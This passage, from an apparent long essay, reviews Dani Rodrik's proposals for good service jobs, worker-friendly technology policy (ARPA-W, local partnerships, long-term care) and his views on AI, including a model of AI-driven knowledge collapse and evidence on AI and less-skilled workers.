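| Retail salespersons | 3.9 | −0.5% | $34,580 |
| Customer service representatives | 2.8 | −5.5% | $42,830 |
| Cashiers | 3.2 | −9.9% | $31,190 |

Jayati Ghosh, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, discussed Rodrik's book with him at Planetary Choices' May 2026 symposium, *Beyond Trade-offs*. She agreed that manufacturing will not supply the jobs, but argued that countries still need it for innovation and learning. India tried to skip manufacturing and go straight to software, but she said it is now a net importer of software because so much of it comes installed on phones and laptops. They disagree mostly about emphasis, since Rodrik wants separate policies for innovation and would not expect them to produce good jobs as a by-product.

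### Technology as a choice

Better service jobs won't last if new technology keeps taking over the work of people with ordinary skills. Workers are usually advised to learn whatever skills the technology requires. Rodrik and Stantcheva argue that a country can also develop technology that suits the workers it already has, an idea they take from the economists Anthony Atkinson and Daron Acemoglu.

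Rodrik and Stantcheva open with the example of Tesla, which in 2016 announced a fully automated factory for its Model 3. By mid-2018 the automation had failed, the company was close to financial collapse, and it had to open a new assembly line staffed by people. They use the story to show that businesses can choose among technologies and sometimes put too much faith in machines. But Tesla's losses pushed it to correct that mistake without government help. The case for steering technology depends more on situations where automation is profitable for the firm but bad for society.

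Rodrik names six influences on the direction of technology. The most direct is public research, which governments already steer toward priorities such as weapons and clean energy and could also steer toward labor-friendly technology. Venture capitalists look for returns they can collect fairly quickly, so they may pass over inventions whose benefits come slowly or go to society at large. Taxes matter because most rich countries subsidize investment in equipment and tax labor, which can make a machine cheaper than a worker even if it does the job no better.

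Competition from low-wage countries also pushes firms in rich countries to save labor. Innovators' norms matter too, since a small community concentrated in a few cities decides what seems worth inventing. Rodrik hopes these norms can change, as attitudes to the environment have. The last influence is worker power. If managers need their employees' agreement before they introduce a major technology, workers may block useful innovations, but they may also block what Acemoglu and his co-authors call "so-so technologies", which replace people without raising productivity much.

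The list makes it hard to believe that technology follows a fixed path, though it gives little indication of how far any one policy could change it. Governments can rewrite a tax code or a research budget but have much less control over foreign competition or the beliefs of engineers.

### ARPA-W

Rodrik's most specific proposal is ARPA-W, a federal research agency whose W stands for workers. The model is DARPA, the defense research agency that helped create the internet and GPS. Rodrik suggests that ARPA-W should initially look for technologies that:

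- add to what workers with intermediate skills can do,
- widen the range of tasks they can perform,
- help them adapt services to individual customers, and
- raise labor's share of the value produced.

The overall aim is to let workers do things they cannot do now, instead of taking over their present tasks.

DARPA hires program directors from universities, industry and government for terms of three to five years. They agree on precise but provisional milestones with each research team, and in a large proportion of projects they later change or drop some. Teams report every quarter, and the agency rates each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed a milestone but should recover, or red if it has missed a critical one and may fail. After a red rating, the director visits more often and works with the team on a solution. If that fails, the director sends a warning letter, usually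 three to six months before ending the project. The agency can also give more money to projects that do unusually well.

ARPA-W was still only an idea in December 2025, when Rodrik's slides listed it as "an ARPA-W?". The US government set up a similar agency for health research in March 2022, so the format has political support. The closest programs to his wider plan that Rodrik could cite in 2022 were two competitions in the American Rescue Plan, one with $1 billion for regional industries and the other with $500 million for training designed with employers. Both fund local partnerships rather than the invention of labor-friendly technology.

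### The local bargain, and how it could work in long-term care

Rodrik's other proposal would create a bargain between local governments and firms. Mayors, civic groups and businesses would compete for federal money by setting a goal, such as creating a certain number of good jobs by a certain date. The winners would offer firms customized training, business advice, infrastructure or help with technology. In return, firms would make provisional commitments on the number and level of jobs they would create. A firm would lose support if it failed to report, lied, or kept missing targets that similar firms had met.

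American states and cities already spend heavily to attract employers, but mostly through business tax incentives rather than services. Tim Bartik, an economist who has long studied these incentives, estimates that they cost more than $46 billion a year, while customized training and advisory services get about $1 billion. The average large subsidy deal is worth $160 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $107,000 per job. Bartik finds that services can create jobs at a much lower cost.

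Rodrik's most detailed example is long-term care. The industry employs several times as many Americans as car making does, and it cannot find enough workers. Consumers face a shortage of affordable care, which Rodrik attributes to the poor quality of the jobs. Aides earn little, and many who work in people's homes aren't allowed to change a bandage or give eye drops, which makes it hard for them to become more productive.

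Under his program, a local partnership would train aides to do more, and regulators would adjust the rules that limit their work. Researchers would develop digital tools that show aides in real time how a patient is doing. Employers would let aides use their knowledge of patients to adjust meals, schedules and treatment. If this worked, fewer aides would quit and fewer patients would end up in hospitals or nursing homes, and the savings could pay for higher wages. Better pay could make workers more willing to take on more responsibility.

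However, the savings may not go to the employer. If a patient stays out of the hospital, public insurance gets most of the savings, but the home-care agency pays the aide. Unless the insurer passes on some of the money, the agency has little reason to raise wages. Rodrik accepts that higher reimbursement rates and minimum wages may help, but sees productivity as the most reliable source of better jobs. Ghosh would rely more on public money. At the symposium, she proposed taxing highly productive, concentrated industries to pay for care, because she does not expect markets to move the money on their own.

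### Objections to the program

Officials would have to judge which technologies help workers before anyone has used them. Rodrik says the difference is often easy to see. Tesla wanted a factory with almost no workers, while BMW and Mercedes designed their automation around people. For harder cases, he cites Acemoglu's suggestion to measure whether a technology raises or lowers labor's share of income. The test is flawed because wages can rise while labor's share falls, as the previous section showed. An agency that applied it strictly could reject technology that would have raised pay.

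Rodrik's answer to the complaint that governments can't pick winners is more convincing. Venture capitalists can't reliably pick them either, and they accept many failures because a few successes cover the losses. The US Department of Energy guaranteed $535 million in loans to Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011, but it also supported a $465 million loan to Tesla, which repaid it early. Rodrik thinks the important thing is that officials stop supporting projects that fail. That would be harder for ARPA-W than for a solar program, because a research team could meet every target and still produce a tool that employers later use to cut staff.

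Solyndra also illustrates the danger that firms capture the programs. Its main private investor raised money for Barack Obama, and officials approved the guarantee in record time although the price of silicon, on which the company's prospects depended, was already collapsing. Rodrik would give worker and community groups a role in the local programs, partly to prevent this. He admits that capture can happen but says this is true of practically any policy. However, the risk is greater in his programs than with a fixed tax credit, because they give officials more discretion. Fixed rules have not prevented abuse either. In the federal Opportunity Zones, where investors qualify automatically for tax breaks, the main beneficiaries have been those with good connections.

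Other critics doubt that governments can do what Rodrik proposes. CEME's *‘Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World’ by Dani Rodrik* objects that Rodrik rejects technocracy but offers solutions that almost require it. Marcel Fratzscher, president of the German Institute for Economic Research, praised productivism at the symposium but worried that governments nearly everywhere are losing the ability to solve problems, partly because of debt and shocks from abroad. Rodrik generally answers that governments build this ability through practice. That may be true of a local training office, but practice does little to reduce the national debt that concerns Fratzscher.

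The evidence on results is encouraging but limited. David Neumark and Helen Simpson reviewed policies aimed at particular places and found that subsidies tend to increase jobs and investment when officials screen applicants and check the results. Tax breaks open to every firm in a zone generally do worse. In Britain, a program that paid up to 35 percent of investment costs in poor areas raised employment in smaller firms, although it subsidized equipment rather than good jobs. Employer-linked training has the strongest evidence behind it but has remained very small. Rodrik says there is no systematic evidence on the local partnerships he admires. DARPA's record shows that an agency can manage uncertain research well, but its work has not included creating jobs for workers such as home-care aides.

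The plan also needs productivity to rise quickly in services, where it has traditionally risen slowly. Rodrik sees signs of change in new digital platforms and new ways of organizing work. He cites research by Tianyu Fan, Michael Peters and Fabrizio Zilibotti, who found that productivity gains in local consumer services such as shops and restaurants drove much of India's growth. He concedes in his slides that an economy built this way will grow more slowly, but he hopes the growth will be more widely shared.

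Higher productivity could reduce service jobs, as it did in manufacturing. Rodrik found no country where growth in factory output offset the jobs lost to higher productivity, and the projected loss of about 300,000 cashier jobs suggests that retail employment could shrink too. Care is a more promising place to start because an aging population will need much more of it, but that growing demand also makes care a poor guide to what would happen in retail.

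## What Rodrik says about AI

AI played a small part in Rodrik's 2022 proposal for a research agency for workers. He took three examples of labor-friendly technology from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In schools, AI could tailor lessons to each student, which would give teachers more specialized work. In health care, it could help nurses and aides diagnose and treat conditions that had required a doctor. The third example, from manufacturing, was augmented and virtual reality that helps people and robots do precision work together, so it was not really about AI.

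By 2026 AI had become much more important to Rodrik's hopes for service jobs. In *Manufacturing won't save us—but the service sector might*, an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast interview from about a year into Trump's second term, he said that factory robots mostly replace workers, but nothing inherent in AI makes it do the same. He argued that AI can pass on the most experienced workers' knowledge to less skilled ones. With the right tools, a care aide could make diagnostic decisions that used to require a registered nurse or even a doctor, perhaps with a better-trained colleague on call. Some countries are trying care robots instead, but Rodrik blames the shortage of care workers on the poor quality of the jobs. He doubts that employers and inventors have enough incentive to develop the tools he wants, and his March 2026 column leaves open whether AI will broaden jobs or narrow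 them.

### The April 2026 column

Rodrik's fullest statement on AI is a column of April 13, 2026, *To work for us, AI must not think for us*. He begins by describing how AI helps with his own research. It finds datasets, runs statistical tests and produces tables and charts, with sensible comments on what the results mean and how they relate to earlier work. In less than half an hour, it does work that would take a research assistant several days.

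He expects others to benefit too. Entrepreneurs can get cheap marketing and consulting, junior customer-service agents can draw on the skills of senior colleagues, and gig workers and craftsmen can take on more demanding work. Rodrik thinks that because AI gives everyone greater capabilities, the people who start with the fewest could gain the most. He contrasts this with earlier automation, whose main purpose was to replace workers on assembly lines and in sales and clerical jobs.

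Rodrik worries about people handing their thinking over to AI. He regards choosing and framing research questions as his own job and his main competitive advantage. But his AI tools already suggest what to study next, and he can imagine giving in and letting them choose. They also influence how he sees other people's research by telling him how it relates to his own. Rodrik considers "the displacement of human thought" an even greater risk than job losses, the main focus of public debate. If people let AI think for them, they lose some of their collective ability to think and some of their reason to learn how.

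Rodrik proposes social and professional norms for the use of AI. Researchers might have to disclose in detail how they used it, and journals and universities could give much more weight to work that came from a human mind. Bodies such as the nonprofit Partnership on AI could spread general principles. He also wants new government regulation but does not say what it should require. The specific proposals mostly concern academic research, which is a small part of the problem he describes. They may also conflict, since a researcher who would lose a promotion for relying on AI has good reason not to disclose it.

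Three days later, in Louis de Catheu's interview *Réindustrialiser n'est pas la solution* (2026), Rodrik repeated that AI could help young, inexperienced or less educated workers, but added that large companies and knowledge professionals were so far getting most of the benefit from new technologies. None of the columns and interviews he lists on his *Commentary* page from then until August 19, 2026 has AI in its title. In September he turned to poorer countries in Hanson, Rodrik and Sandhu's *Rethinking Development* (2026), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine about why economic development will look very different in the future than it did in the past. This fits his doubts that poor countries can industrialize with modern factory technology.

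### The model behind the warning

Rodrik takes his worst-case scenario from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper by the MIT researchers Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. They assume that good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to understand diseases and know the patient's symptoms. In the model, knowledge of the particular case is worthless without general knowledge.

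People who make an effort to learn gain general knowledge and knowledge about their particular case at once, but the general knowledge mostly benefits others. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare software bug. She gains mainly from fixing her own system, while a public explanation of the fix would mostly help other people later. AI gives advice about the particular case and, in the basic model, adds nothing to general knowledge.

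Each person keeps making an effort, e, until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

Δ · G(X) · λ · g(s + λe + τ) = e^(α−1)

Here X is the stock of general knowledge, G(X) is the chance of getting the general part of a problem right, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The person already knows s about her own case and learns λ more with each unit of effort. Δ is the extra value of getting both parts right, and α sets how steeply the burden of effort rises. g is the benefit of knowing the case slightly better, and this benefit shrinks as that knowledge improves. A larger stock of general knowledge therefore makes effort more worthwhile, and more accurate AI advice makes it less so.

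The stock of general knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + κNeₜ) + Σ²

A community of N people adds κ to the stock with each unit of effort. The last term, Σ², represents how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. When AI improves, people make less effort and the next generation inherits less general knowledge. That makes learning less rewarding for the next generation, so they make even less effort. People in the model act sensibly, because each person decides better with the AI's help. The harm comes from an externality, like the one Rodrik sees when a firm closes a plant.

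Whether general knowledge declines or collapses depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. This responsiveness, ε = 1/(α−1), is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1 percent. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is close to zero, obsolescence removes about Σ²X² of it each period, while people choose an effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is below 4, effort shrinks more slowly than the losses, so the stock recovers. Better AI then lowers general knowledge without starting a self-reinforcing collapse. If ε is above 4, effort shrinks faster than the losses, and a community that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the amount needed to avoid this, and beyond a certain accuracy the community loses all its general knowledge however much it starts with.

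In both cases, AI accuracy beyond some point reduces long-run welfare. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar therefore consider a permanent cap on the accuracy of AI advice, preceded by a temporary ban if general knowledge has already fallen too far. Rodrik does not propose either measure. A less drastic option is to improve how people share what they learn, which always helps in the model.

Rodrik calls the collapse "only a theoretical possibility for now" and says that better outcomes are possible under different assumptions. He still thinks the danger is real, and warns that people could destroy the knowledge AI relies on. The researchers share that concern, but their basic equations don't include it. In those equations, the AI's advice stays accurate and becomes useless only because people no longer understand enough to apply it.

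An ε above 4 means that a 10 percent fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by more than a third, which is a very strong response. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that the researchers do not estimate how sharply people reduce their effort, although the result depends on it. The response is probably weaker in professions such as medicine, where everyone has to complete years of training.

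The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is also too strong. AI can already produce new mathematics, for instance, because a computer can check the proofs. In an extension of the model that allows for such discoveries, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, though better advice still reduces it. If AI improves at both advice and discovery, the net effect on the stock could be positive or negative.

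The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and co-authors found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms. Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats, or that people may have spent the time they saved on harder problems. A move to private chats is only partly reassuring, because other programmers can't read them. Work on harder problems would be a much better reason for optimism, but that explanation needs evidence.

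### Whether AI helps less-skilled workers

Rodrik hopes AI tools will give junior agents the advice a senior colleague would, but he fears the same advice will give them less reason to acquire the skill themselves. Even if their learning did not suffer, greater productivity would not guarantee them jobs.

Customer service is a useful test because it is one of Rodrik's examples. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that support agents with an AI assistant resolved problems faster, and that less experienced agents gained most. This is good evidence that AI can raise the productivity of the workers Rodrik has in mind. But if each agent handles 10 percent more calls and the number of calls stays the same, a company needs about 9 percent fewer agents.

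Measured job losses from AI were still small across the economy in 2025. American companies announced 1.2 million layoffs that year, 58 percent more than the year before, and more than 50,000 of them, or roughly 4 percent, were directly related to AI, according to Fortune (February 2026). Layoff counts don't include jobs that companies never fill, though, and young workers may lose most there.

Rodrik's account of his own research also gives reason to doubt that AI helps less experienced workers most. In his example, AI makes a senior professor more productive by doing work that would otherwise have gone to an assistant, though an assistant with the same tools could also do more.

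Even the encouraging studies may not apply to care work. In an interview with Fortune (June 2026), Acemoglu agreed that most research on AI and productivity covers easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. Rodrik's best example of technology that improves care jobs is from the Netherlands, where he says self-managed teams of about a dozen workers provide around 20 percent of care. They use technology to handle billing and scheduling without middle managers, and he says quality is higher and turnover costs are much lower. But this example mainly shows the benefit of giving workers more control, and does not test whether AI can enable an aide to do a diagnostician's work.

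### Pro-worker AI and its limits

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, makes the most detailed case for the kind of AI Rodrik wants. It defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It distinguishes five kinds of technology: those that make labor more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, level differences in expertise, or create new tasks. Only the last kind is unambiguously good for workers.

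They illustrate the definition with hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in 2024. One tool would guide an untrained person through every step of a repair. Another would help a trained mechanic interpret data, choose tests and practice on realistic cases. The first would open the work to more people but make the mechanics' training less valuable, and their pay could fall.

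This is a problem for Rodrik's claim that AI will help people with less skill. An aide who can do some of a nurse's work may earn more, but the task is new only to the aide, and the nurse may lose out. If the tool is so good that anyone can use it, employers may not have to pay the aide much either. Rodrik's test for ARPA-W, that technology should let workers do what they cannot do now, does not rule this out. He would also need to ask whether the tool rewards skills that workers still have to learn.

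Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think AI will probably automate many core customer-service roles, but they expect collaboration to work better than automation in many more cases. An automated system has to be right almost every time, while an AI that advises an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes the expert will catch. That argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. They blame the shortage of pro-worker tools on developers' incentives and the field's fascination with machines that exceed all human abilities. They share several of Rodrik's remedies, including tax reform, worker voice and looser licensing rules, and add stronger competition policy and protection for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI.

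In *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that steering technology does more good where the safety net is less efficient, which supports Rodrik's case for it in the United States. As technology makes labor less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a critical threshold its benefits decline and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. Any steering that remains should aim increasingly at human well-being rather than workers' productivity.

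Suppose a jobs program wants to preserve a job that pays $30,000, and that losing it would cost other people $10,800, the top of the range Rodrik cites for joblessness. If a machine can do the work for $20,000, a $10,000 subsidy keeps the worker employed and is worth paying. If the machine costs only $5,000, the subsidy has to be $25,000, more than the estimated benefit to others. Rodrik thinks the true social cost of losing good jobs is much higher, so he could justify subsidies for longer as machines get cheaper. But he could no longer answer the complaint about make-work by saying that he wants workers to produce more.

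On the podcast, Rodrik compared an economy built around manufacturing to an oil state, where a tiny, very productive sector supports everyone else through transfers or invented jobs. When the host, Ralph Ranalli, said this sounded like the future that technology leaders predict, Rodrik agreed. He said that a universal basic income might have a role as a floor, but that a society in which AI and machines do basically all the jobs would be dystopian.

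Rodrik's argument about broken promises suggests that governments should plan for redistribution before the threshold is reached. By then the owners of AI may be powerful enough to refuse to pay. If so, the safety net has to grow while the jobs program still works. Rodrik wants a robust safety net alongside his program, but he has not said how it should change if labor loses most of its value.

### How far he compares AI with globalization

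Rodrik made his clearest comparison between AI and globalization on the same podcast. Ranalli asked whether large job losses from AI could start a movement for public control of technology. Rodrik replied that national governments would have to lead, and that this would need "the equivalent of how we got a backlash against hyper-globalization". He then predicted "a backlash against tech control of our national policy agenda", though not under the Trump administration.

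That is a prediction about the political power of technology companies, and Rodrik seems to welcome it as a way to get better policy. But earlier in the interview he said that demagogues find it easier to blame immigrants, minorities or foreign countries where good jobs disappear, and that automation and AI could easily dwarf the China shock unless governments act first. He does not explain why AI would turn voters against technology companies when lost factory jobs turned many of them against foreigners. In the interview with de Catheu, he again blamed a weak response to economic and technological change for insecurity that helped the far right, but he was talking about technology in general.

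Rodrik ends the April column by asking people to discuss what they want AI to do for them, instead of what AI will do to them. This closely resembles his objection to leaders who treated globalization like the weather, but the parallel is an inference, because the column does not mention globalization. He also does not demand democratic consent to AI in the column, since he leaves much of the work to professional norms. He comes closest on the podcast, where he says that how people use AI "should be under our control".
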